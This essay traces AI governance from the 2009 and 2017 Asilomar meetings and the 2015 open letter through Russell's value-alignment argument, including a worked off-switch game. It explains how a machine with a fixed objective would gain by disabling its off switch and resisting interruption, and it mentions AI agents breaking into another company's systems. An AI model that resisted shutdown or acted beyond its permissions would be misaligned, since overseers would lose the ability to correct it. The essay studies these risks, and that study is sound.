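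The biologists had also raised the alarm themselves in 1974, when the public had not been thinking about recombinant DNA. By 2009 futurists, novelists and film-makers had already alarmed the public about AI, and the panel met partly to answer them. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, law professor Hank Greely suggests that an "Asilomar" is a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until they can meet to sort out the issues. The 2009 meeting does not fit that definition because it did not follow a call for a moratorium.

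One of the panel's three subgroups considered the pace of AI, popular concerns about it and the control of intelligent machines. Its members reviewed Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, along with attempts to write rules of behaviour for autonomous systems. Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panellists still wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely the different versions were. The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely.

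These recommendations do not fit together well. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was premature to announce that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman also proposed to share why scientists felt comfortable, but they did not give those reasons in the interim report, perhaps because they meant to save them for the final one.

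Two of the subgroups raised concerns that have held up better than the reassurance about control. The subgroup on shorter-term problems recommended research on privacy, on passing control between people and machines, and on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty. It expected that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malicious software that learns about its targets, and it wanted defensive work to start before any such attack occurred. The other subgroup considered who would be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw, and how people are affected when a machine appears to care about them but has no feelings.

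No funder turned the recommendations into conditions for grants, and the panel had not asked for that. The panel had a more lasting influence as a precedent for studying AI's effects. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) describes it as the origin of a standing project, based at Stanford, that reports periodically on AI and society. The co-chairs concluded that attention to social consequences would let society "reap the maximal benefits of AI advances". This is an early case of the field's main association writing about the outcomes of AI for society as a whole. But the panel was confident that the benefits would come, and it proposed additional research topics without suggesting that anyone drop an existing one.

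About five years later, Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think that progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were beginning to see.

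### Does the comparison with DNA research hold?

News outlets returned to the precedent in 2026, when AI leaders made a more demanding proposal. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cited the 1975 conference as a case of people managing a new risk. In October WBUR's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) introduced a radio report on biologists who had solved the collective action problem that nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does.

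Grace had tested the comparison in 2015 to find out whether efforts to make AI safe were unrealistically ambitious. She found that the two cases had a lot in common. Both risks were new and hard to reason about, and a serious mistake in either might leave no chance to learn from it. But leading biologists had organised the response to recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could do that year, not about something 15 or more years away. By September 2026, AI looked more like the biology of 1974 in both respects than it had in 2009 or 2015. Heads of AI companies were asking for the slowdown, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems.

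The astronomer Martin Rees told Grace that the field's small size probably made agreement easier in 1975. The number of developers is not obviously a greater obstacle for AI, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, while recombinant DNA soon became simple enough for a high-school experiment. But the companies just behind the leaders are an obstacle, because they would catch up if the leaders stopped.

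The two cases differ more clearly in their funding. Basic research in biology depended on public money, so one agency, the NIH, could make recommendations a condition of funding. AI companies rely on investment and sales, and no government grant pays for their largest models. The moratorium is a partial counterexample, because everyone kept to it for seven months before any funder required anything. The NIH added a way to keep rules in force after the excitement had passed.

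People who think a pause in AI would fail usually cite commercial pressure. The Homeland Security Newswire article says that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for the market before selling shares to the public. The history of biotechnology is less discouraging. Companies followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities did, since they had more money to spend on safety and good reasons to comply. But by then the guidelines let them do nearly everything they wanted, whereas a slowdown would cost an AI company revenue from the start.

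Cheating was also harder for the biologists. They worked for discoveries and reputation, so a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish to benefit, and publishing would have revealed the breach. An AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how it was trained. The radio report's description is therefore a little misleading. The biologists did face a collective action problem, but a mild one, because the list of forbidden experiments was short and they had little to gain from breaking the moratorium in secret.

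Berg thought the Asilomar model would fail in disputes full of economic self-interest, and he advised publicly funded scientists to seek agreement with the public before commercial interests arrived. AI was closer to that early stage in 2009 than it was later, because universities still did much of the leading research, but the panel that met at Asilomar that year saw no reason to hurry.

Hazards in AI are also harder to sort. A biologist in 1974 could read two short descriptions and know whether a planned experiment was on the list. The containment levels of 1975 were guesses, but they were based on things scientists could look up, such as the source of the DNA and the hardiness of the host. Anthropic loosely modelled the numbered levels in its 2023 safety policy on laboratory biosafety levels. But developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, and the skills that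 help it write software also help it break into computers. AI developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because a stolen copy of a model works as well outside the laboratory as inside.

The Asilomar precedent helps least with rivalry between states. In 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. In 1975 a third of the participants came from abroad and Britain was already drawing up its own rules. Competition between governments did not threaten the agreement, partly because the organisers had kept weapons off the agenda on the grounds that scientists had no control over them. The Soviet Union was by then building a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

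## What purpose did the meetings of 2015 and 2017 give to AI?

The Future of Life Institute convened a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had set up the institute the year before to reduce the risk that new technology destroys humanity. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the smaller, unworried panel of 2009, helped to organise the meeting. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find research that would "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls".

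The 11 members of the organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, then the most prominent company trying to build general intelligence. Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had written the standard AI textbook together, were also members. The guests included economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as AI researchers. The organisers wanted people to speak candidly, so participants agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission, and the institute, unlike the biologists of 1975, admitted no journalists.

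After an opening overview, the programme gave half a day each to the economy, to how and when human-level AI might arrive, to the intelligence explosion, and to law and ethics. The legal session started from the problem that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 road deaths a year in the United States, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved. In the session on the intelligence explosion, Selman spoke alongside Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had kept that debate going outside the laboratories, joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. AI researchers had discussed the idea mostly among themselves in 2009, but six years later people who had long warned about it spoke alongside people who were trying to build advanced AI.

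### "Neutral with respect to purpose"

Within a week, participants and others had signed an open letter. On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the institute later counted 11,251.

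The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins by describing AI research as having focused for about 20 years on building intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in some environment. It connects "intelligence" with rationality as economists and statisticians understand it, roughly the ability to make good decisions. Rationality in this sense concerns how well someone pursues a goal, whatever the goal is, so this definition of the field leaves the goal for someone else to choose.

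The signatories added that AI had so far focused largely on "techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". A route-planning program is neutral because it finds the fastest road for an ambulance or a getaway car. Marvin Minsky's learning machine of 1955 was also neutral, since it needed to be given a criterion of success but would have accepted any criterion.

The claim is fair about AI's techniques but less so about the field, because funders had purposes all along. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative, for example, paid for AI research with particular uses in war in mind. The words "largely" and "techniques" keep the sentence accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from it that nobody had directed AI before 2015.

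The signatories wanted research to focus "not only on making AI more capable, but also" on making it benefit society. They called such work "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself" and cited the 2009 panel as an earlier example. By their own account, they were adding social benefit to the field's purpose while keeping capability as part of it.

The signatories then oversimplified what it means for AI to be beneficial. They recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial: our AI systems must do what we want them to do". But a system that does what its owner wants may be bad for everyone else. Doing what "we" want is beneficial only if "we" means all of humanity, and people want different things.

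The letter came with a longer document on what researchers could do, later published as a paper. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, offered examples of worthwhile research and said that the list was not exhaustive. Some of the examples belong to economics, law and ethics. They sorted the problems in computer science into four kinds:

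- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification has no unwanted effects;
- security, or keeping outsiders from manipulating the system;
- control, or letting people correct the system once it is running.

In Norbert Wiener's example, a bottle factory ruins its owner by making as many bottles as he asked for. The factory would pass verification but fail validity. Only validity requires researchers to ask what people really want. Verification and security are as useful for building missiles as for building ambulances. Much of the research was therefore neutral about purpose, but it was new because AI researchers had rarely treated these problems as central to their subject.

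The letter's signatories were a broad group. Yudkowsky thought that advanced AI would probably be disastrous by default, while Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, thought such fears far-fetched. Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also signed. They could all agree because the letter called for more research of one kind without calling for less of any other.

### What $10 million paid for

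Funding followed the letter almost at once. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity". Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a critique for the Federation of German Scientists, reports that the money supported 37 projects. The institute announced them in July 2015, in a first round worth about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

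As far as its 1955 letter shows, the Rockefeller Foundation had not asked what the Dartmouth machines would be good for. Musk's gift funded research on that question. His purpose matched the one stated in the 2015 letter, so the letter was more than a change of wording. But the gift was small compared with what companies were spending on AI capability. Google had reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014.

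The grant recipients reported on their work in January 2017, at a two-day workshop before the institute's next conference. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme. Russell and four others spoke on value learning, in which a machine works out what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. Selman and others spoke on verification and on systems that can safely modify themselves. Other groups covered control and uncertainty, governance and ethics, education, and forecasting. Several recipients, such as Selman, Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, already had long careers in AI. Some of their funded work probably grew out of their existing research, but the grants gave them a reason to connect it to safety.

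### How Asilomar chose its principles

The next conference took place at Asilomar on 5–8 January 2017. All seven members of its scientific committee had been on the committee for Puerto Rico. The sponsors included Musk and Tallinn.

The institute wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it went about this:

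1. The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They shortened the list by merging the views that overlapped.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.
4. At Asilomar small groups discussed the principles. They wrote some new ones, improved others and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one.
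5. The organisers surveyed everyone on each version and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The final list had twenty-three principles. One signatory told the Future of Life Institute that it was "something like a meta-analysis" of principles from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE, and that people would have to work to clarify it.

This procedure was more careful than the biologists' overnight drafting in 1975. However, a 90% threshold favours vague wording, because definite wording is more likely to draw objections and a principle fails if one participant in nine rejects it. The principle on weapons may be an example. In July 2015 the institute had published another open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The 2017 principle is only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous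 weapons should be avoided". Bartosch and colleagues object that it outlaws nothing.

The threshold also measures agreement only among the people the institute invited. They had come to a conference called "Beneficial AI", so few were likely to vote against making AI beneficial. FIfF (2018), a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, likewise argues that the conference's motto had already set the tone and direction of the principles.

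The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) arranges them in three groups.

| Group | Numbers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1–5 | The goal of research, funding, contact with policy-makers, cooperation among researchers, races between developers |
| Ethics and values | 6–18 | Safety, explaining failures, responsibility, human values, privacy, sharing the benefits, human control, weapons |
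| Longer-term issues | 19–23 | Limits of capability, planning, catastrophic risks, self-improvement, superintelligence |

Nineteen of the 23 principles use the word "should". Only three use "must", and two of those are about the longer term. One requires planning for catastrophic risks. The other requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid growth. The 2017 principles treat self-improvement, which was a research topic in the Dartmouth proposal, as a hazard.

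Principle 10, on value alignment, is close to Wiener's warning of 1960. Under it, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that people can count on to align with human values. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told the institute that robots would not revolt but would "try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM and one of the organisers, thought the principle was too narrow and wanted it to also cover systems that only advise a person who makes the final decision.

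### Beneficial instead of undirected

The first principle, the plainest statement of purpose from any of these meetings, is that the goal of AI research should be "to create not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence".

The 1955 conjecture is a claim about what can be done with every feature of intelligence. Evidence could count against it, for instance if some part of thinking turned out to be impossible to describe precisely. The 2017 principle is about what the goal of research should be, so no experiment could refute it, and people can only accept, reject or ignore it. The two therefore cannot contradict each other. The principle even depends on something like the conjecture, since it would be pointless to say what kind of intelligence to create if nobody could create any.

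It is fairer to compare the principle with the four aims of 1955, such as making machines use language. A researcher can test whether a program uses language, but cannot test whether it is beneficial, because the benefit depends on who uses it and what they do with it, perhaps years later. The new goal is therefore harder to pursue than the old ones, and failure is much harder to detect.

The wording also became stronger between the two meetings. The 2015 letter called for benefit as well as capability. Principle 1, from 2017, makes benefit *the* goal of AI research, which, read literally, leaves no room for capability as an end in itself. Few participants can have read it so strictly, because principle 2 again treats work on benefit as an addition to other AI research. It says that investments in AI should "be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". If all AI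 research already aimed at benefit, this separate funding would be unnecessary.

Bartosch and colleagues object that contrasting undirected with beneficial intelligence is illogical, because "directed" and "beneficial" belong to different categories. Something can be useful without having been directed, and people can carefully direct something towards harm. Blue and Hogan repeat the objection, which is correct if "undirected" means uncontrolled. But the principle makes more sense when read with the 2015 letter, where the complaint was that AI's techniques were neutral about purpose. On that reading, undirected intelligence is a capability developed without asking what it is for, and the principle is that researchers should ask this about the capabilities they develop.

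That reading still leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit. Bartosch and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons are very "useful" to the companies that produce them. Part of their argument depends on that word, whereas the principle uses "beneficial", and a thing can be useful to its owner without being good for people. But they are right that the principles give no way of settling disagreements. Automation may make goods cheaper for millions of people and put thousands out of work. Principle 14 says that AI should benefit "as many people as possible", but this does not help weigh a small gain for many against a large loss for a few. Principle 15 calls for the new prosperity to be shared broadly, and Bartosch and colleagues think this would take a different economic system, which nobody at Asilomar proposed.

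### An agreement that hid a disagreement

Nine in ten participants could support a principle and still disagree much about its subject. Principle 19, called Capability Caution, for example, states that since there is no consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

The sentence rules out only strong assumptions, so someone who doubts that machines will ever match people can accept it by holding that doubt less firmly. It also concerns only upper limits, so sceptics have to make almost all of the compromise, and someone who expects superintelligence within ten years has nothing to give up.

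Daniel Weld, co-author of *The First Law of Robotics*, told the institute that as a scientist he agreed with the principle, since he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding to kill people by itself.

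Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew the opposite lesson. He said that cryptographers assume the worst case by default, and that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because no harm would follow if they were wrong. This argument is sound when preparation takes little attention away from other problems, but Weld's point was that people preparing for superintelligence give less attention to unemployment.

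Bartosch and colleagues disagree with both. In their view, if nobody knows whether general AI will arrive or how dangerous it might be, states should agree on red lines beforehand and enforce them. They apply the precautionary principle from European law, under which uncertainty about a serious hazard is a reason to act early. They think Capability Caution avoids setting any such limits.

All three positions start from the same lack of consensus, and principle 19 is compatible with each. It still records a change in what participants believed. The 2009 panel had suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Eight years later, a larger group that included Selman, one of the panel's two chairs, would not assume a limit to what AI could do.

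### Who was at the meeting?

Blue and Hogan make the most sustained case against the conference. They argue that the institute invited a wealthy and mostly white elite with a financial stake in AI, and used the prestige of the 1975 conference to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They say the institute gave the public no part in setting the agenda. They call the principles "a harmful diversion" from the damage that automated systems already do.

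Some of their details are wrong. They give the attendance as over 1,000, but Conn's list has about 160 names. They say that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was absent, but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic, is also in the photograph and spoke on the panel about law. Anthony Romero, the executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on the panel about policy.

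Their main complaint still holds after these corrections. The other five scholars they name as missing are not on the list. These include Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, who are known for work on racial and gender bias in automated systems. The principles do not mention bias or discrimination. The closest they come is a call for compatibility with human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, and a question about how to make legal systems fairer. People who had studied those harms might well have asked for something more specific.

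The charge that the meetings diverted attention from present harms is weaker. Only five of the principles concern the longer term, and 13 cover matters such as privacy, court decisions and responsibility for misuse. The conference spent as much time on the economy and on law as on superintelligence. The critics also assume that people who stopped talking about distant risks would talk about present harms instead, which may be true of only some researchers.

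In *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute openly describes its conferences as "invite-only" and defends this as a way to improve coordination and collective thinking. It also put most of the talks online and opened a discussion page with 14 articles and 15 interviews about the principles, including Weld's complaint. These steps partly answer the charge of secrecy, but they do less to answer the charge of exclusion, because the public could comment only after the participants had settled the text.

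A single organisation chose the guests, drafted the first list, ran the surveys and published the final 23 principles. It drew on other groups' reports and asked for rival versions, which limited its influence over the wording, but it had more influence over the choice of topics. An AI conference convened by a trade union or a civil rights group would probably have left out recursive self-improvement, and might have adopted several principles on work.

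### Signatures and votes

The institute published the principles as an open letter. At one count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people had signed, so about a third worked in the field. The total eventually reached 5,720, about half as many as had signed the 2015 letter. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists support from "AI research leaders" at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, but the signatories were individuals, and their support did not commit those companies.

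California's legislature was the most official body to endorse the principles. Its resolution, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and for public policy on AI. The state senate approved the resolution 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The resolution states an opinion and is not binding. Lawmakers could easily reach unanimity, as participants had at Asilomar, because they did not have to choose between the principles and anything else.

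Five years later the lower house passed an almost identical resolution by 74 to 0. The last step CalMatters (2023) lists for it is referral to a senate committee. In an analysis for the California State Assembly, committee staff wrote that the principles were as relevant as ever and were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. The principles do not mention profits, so the staff had read that purpose into them. A conference with so many guests from companies might not have approved it by 90%.

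Other claims of influence are hard to test. The institute calls the principles formative for many later efforts on AI ethics. Later lists do resemble them, but the organisers compiled the principles from earlier reports that other authors could also read. Bartosch and colleagues count two early effects. The University of Montreal decided to develop its own principles, and in 2018 some 60 scientists from 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, for working with an arms manufacturer. The threat is the better example of researchers acting on a purpose, since they were prepared to give up collaborations. But many scientists had opposed autonomous weapons before 2017, so the group might have made the threat without the principles.

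The institute itself made the most demanding use of the text in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quoted principle 20, that people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with care and resources to match its importance, and added that this was not happening. The principle had sounded uncontroversial in 2017, but the letter used it to argue for stopping work. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Blue and Hogan observe that the biologists had paused first and met afterwards.

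### Have the companies avoided a race?

Principle 5, called Race Avoidance, is the clearest test of whether the text affected what companies did. Its content is narrower than its title. It says that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", so a company can comply while working as fast as it likes, provided that it does not skimp on safety to save time.

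In 2018 nobody could have said whether a company was complying with the principle because, as Bartosch and colleagues pointed out, the relevant safety standards did not exist yet. They added that law moves too slowly to supply them. They also doubted that employees could cooperate against their employers' interests. When profit or national security was at stake, a researcher who followed the principle would have to be ready to lose their job.

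Companies have since written their own safety standards and cooperated to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. This is the kind of active cooperation described in the principle, although it covers testing methods and not the pace of development.

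However, Jan Leike, who had sat on a panel at the 2017 workshop about what could go wrong with AGI, resigned in 2024 as a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the company's head, agreed that it had a lot more to do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with those conditions, the clause allows one developer to lower its standards because another has lower ones, which the principle was meant to prevent.

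Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei all spoke at the 2017 Asilomar conference, where Amodei represented OpenAI. By September 2026 they ran three competing AI companies and agreed that the industry should slow down. Their saying so suggests that the cooperation they had discussed at Asilomar had not been enough to restrain them.

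## Is building beneficial AI a new goal or a condition on the old one?

The first Asilomar principle makes beneficial intelligence the goal of AI research but gives no argument for it. Stuart Russell, who helped to organise the 2015 meeting, has supplied one. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, a book of 2019 for general readers, argues that AI researchers have been working to a faulty definition of success. He and Peter Norvig put a short version into the 2020 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If he is right, benefit is something researchers should have required of their machines all along. The argument runs as follows:

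1. AI researchers count a machine as intelligent to the extent that it achieves whatever objective people give it.
2. People cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly.
3. The more capable a machine is, the more harm it does when it pursues the wrong objective.
4. So the definition of AI must change. Researchers should build machines that pursue people's real objectives and stay uncertain about what those are.

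### The standard model

Russell calls the practice described in the first premise the standard model, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Control engineers, statisticians and economists similarly maximise or minimise a quantity they have fixed beforehand. Marvin Minsky's 1955 learning machine fits the model well because its criterion of success was supplied to it. Nathaniel Rochester's brain experiments do not fit, and Russell grants that some early researchers were trying to imitate human thought instead.

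Russell is partly correcting his own work, since he did a good deal to make the first premise true. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he recalls that the old textbooks treated language, search and game playing as separate subjects. He wrote his own, published in late 1994, to present them all as cases of rational decision-making. The book also influenced the law. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has defined an AI system in line with the textbook since 2019, and legislators around the world have drawn on that definition.

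He had already corrected the definition once. Perfect rationality was an impossible standard because no computer can work out the best action even in chess. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, he proposed that researchers look for the program that does best on a given machine, with its limited speed and memory. This correction accounted for the limits of computation but did not change the objective.

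Chess and driving illustrate the second premise. The rules of chess supply the objective. A car with no objective except safety would stay in the garage, so someone has to decide how much risk a journey is worth. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds the questions of how smooth the ride should be and whether fuel efficiency counts. Hardly any researchers believe that people can list everything they care about, but most of the field's algorithms need a specified goal before they can run, so researchers write one that is good enough to get started. The 2020 edition of the textbook describes the standard model as a useful guide so far, but "probably not the right model in the long run". In 2022 Russell went further and called the model a mistake.

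The argument needs the third premise because an incomplete objective does little damage if someone can notice the problem and fix it. Russell draws on Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people may be unable to interrupt the machine in time, and adds that a capable machine has reasons to prevent the interruption. As *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains in its account of this part of the book, a machine with almost any definite objective does better at it by staying switched on and acquiring money and computing power. In an example Russell credits to Minsky, a machine given the task of calculating as many digits of pi as possible turns the planet into a computer.

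The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in the New York Times in 2019 that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, so a machine clever enough to take over the planet would know not to. She has a point about knowledge, since language models can now predict fairly well what people would object to. But a machine could predict an objection without acting on it, just as a fraudster knows what his victims would object to and defrauds them anyway.

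The conclusion is weaker than the premises, because changing the definition of AI isn't the only response. In 2017 Russell mentioned two others, slowing AI down and preventing some kinds of system altogether. He thought both would be extremely difficult, since more intelligent systems have huge economic value and everyone wants them. Step 4 depends on this judgment about politics and markets.

### Bridges that don't fall down

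Russell compares AI with civil engineering. Engineers say they build bridges, without adding "that don't fall down", because a bridge is supposed to stay up. He has made the same point about nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of their main problems and not as a branch of ethics. On this view, the field should eventually stop needing the phrase "beneficial AI".

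The comparison with bridges works well for safety but badly for benefit. An engineer can build a bridge that won't fall down, and an inspector can check it, without settling whether the town needed one. A safe bridge may be of no use to anyone, or it may save commuters ten minutes but displace the families whose houses stood in the way. If the comparison is sound, it shows that keeping AI systems under control is a condition on building them properly, but not that benefit should be part of what "AI" means.

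Changing the definition would also create a practical problem, because if only beneficial machines counted as AI, a law about AI would not cover harmful ones. The OECD's definition requires a system to have explicit or implicit objectives but does not require them to be good, which is sensible in a text that lawmakers use. Russell's proposal makes more sense as a standard for good AI.

Russell has not given up the field's old goal either, and he writes as if he is adding a condition to it. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, his book describes the "ultimate goal" of AI research as a general-purpose method that works across all types of problem. In 2022 he calculated that such a method might be worth $13.5 quadrillion, the present value of the nearly tenfold increase in world output needed to raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a rich country would consider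 respectable. He also described the standard model as an extreme special case of his new one, the case in which people really can specify what they want.

### The off-switch game

*Human Compatible* offers developers three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, had already analysed the effect of this uncertainty in a very simple case.

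A machine that aims to do whatever is best for one person is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off. Only she knows what the action is worth to her.

Suppose that the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Then the options have these expected values:

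- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- waiting, if she never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best by a margin of 4, because she blocks the action when it would be bad and allows it when it would be good. The machine leaves its off switch alone because her decision is evidence about whether the action is good, so nobody has to program it to value the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind never does worse by waiting for a rational person, and does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

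By contrast, a machine built on the standard model already has a value for the action, set by its designers, so it has nothing to learn from her. According to that value, pressing the switch would be a mistake, so the machine does better by disabling the switch unless she is guaranteed never to make a mistake.

People do err, of course. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

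0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

At *e* = 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. This threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong, as it does whenever the possible gain and loss are equal. If the machine assigns probability *p* to the action being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*.

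| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

So the machine's reason to accept a veto weakens as it becomes more confident. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. It is much less reassuring when the machine is confident and wrong. High stakes help somewhat. If the bad outcome in the last row were worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting would be worth −0.1 and waiting about 8.9, so even a machine that was 99% confident would defer. But this works only if the machine gives the disaster some probability, so it doesn't help in the dangerous case, where nobody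 thought of the disaster.

The original paper assumes that the person errs mainly when little is at stake and that the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and errors and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a machine that has information the person lacks, and shows that even a perfectly rational person may not always be able to switch it off.

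The most useful result on the question of goal or condition is that making a machine safer can make it less useful. A designer could make the machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the resulting loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that systems which let people turn them off will probably produce less value. Bridge builders face the same trade-off when they pay for extra steel, and they accept it because a collapse is visible, the law holds them responsible, and no customer wants the cheaper version.

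### Does a science need a social purpose?

One might argue that AI, if it is a science of intelligence, is like number theory, where nobody asks researchers to prove only beneficial theorems. On this view, AI researchers should find out what is possible and leave the uses to everyone else. The 2015 research priorities by Russell and colleagues describe AI's techniques as largely neutral about purpose, which could even serve as a defence of the field.

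The usual reply is that AI researchers build things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) adds that the subject was never neutral, because defining "intelligence", like defining "health", requires judging which abilities are worth having. It also criticizes AI researchers for blurring science and engineering, so that readers may not be able to tell whether a paper reporting a high score is testing a hypothesis or advertising a tool.

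That complaint suggests separating the study of AI from its use. Someone who studies why a search algorithm is slow, or what a program can teach us about memory, owes the public no more than any other scientist does. The off-switch game is itself mathematics with no social purpose built in. Russell's condition applies when someone builds a machine to act in the world. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that companies now quickly turn AI research into products that affect billions of people, so a researcher can't easily treat the uses as someone else's concern.

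### Beneficial to whom?

The off-switch game involves only one person. With two people, an action may be worth +10 to one and −10 to the other. Even perfect information about their preferences may not determine what the machine should do, so someone has to decide whose veto counts.

Russell has never claimed to have solved this. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called differences in human values an intrinsic problem. He said machines might do nothing where values conflict, but that this could be difficult. He hoped a machine could learn the basics from behaviour. A household robot that sees its owner grind beans every morning and then look happy should infer that she values coffee. It should also know not to cook the cat when the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. Almost everyone agrees about these examples, so they don't help with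 disputed questions such as abortion or inheritance tax.

By 2022 Russell had a longer list of difficulties:

- some people want others to suffer;
- some wants are for status, which one person gains only if another loses it;
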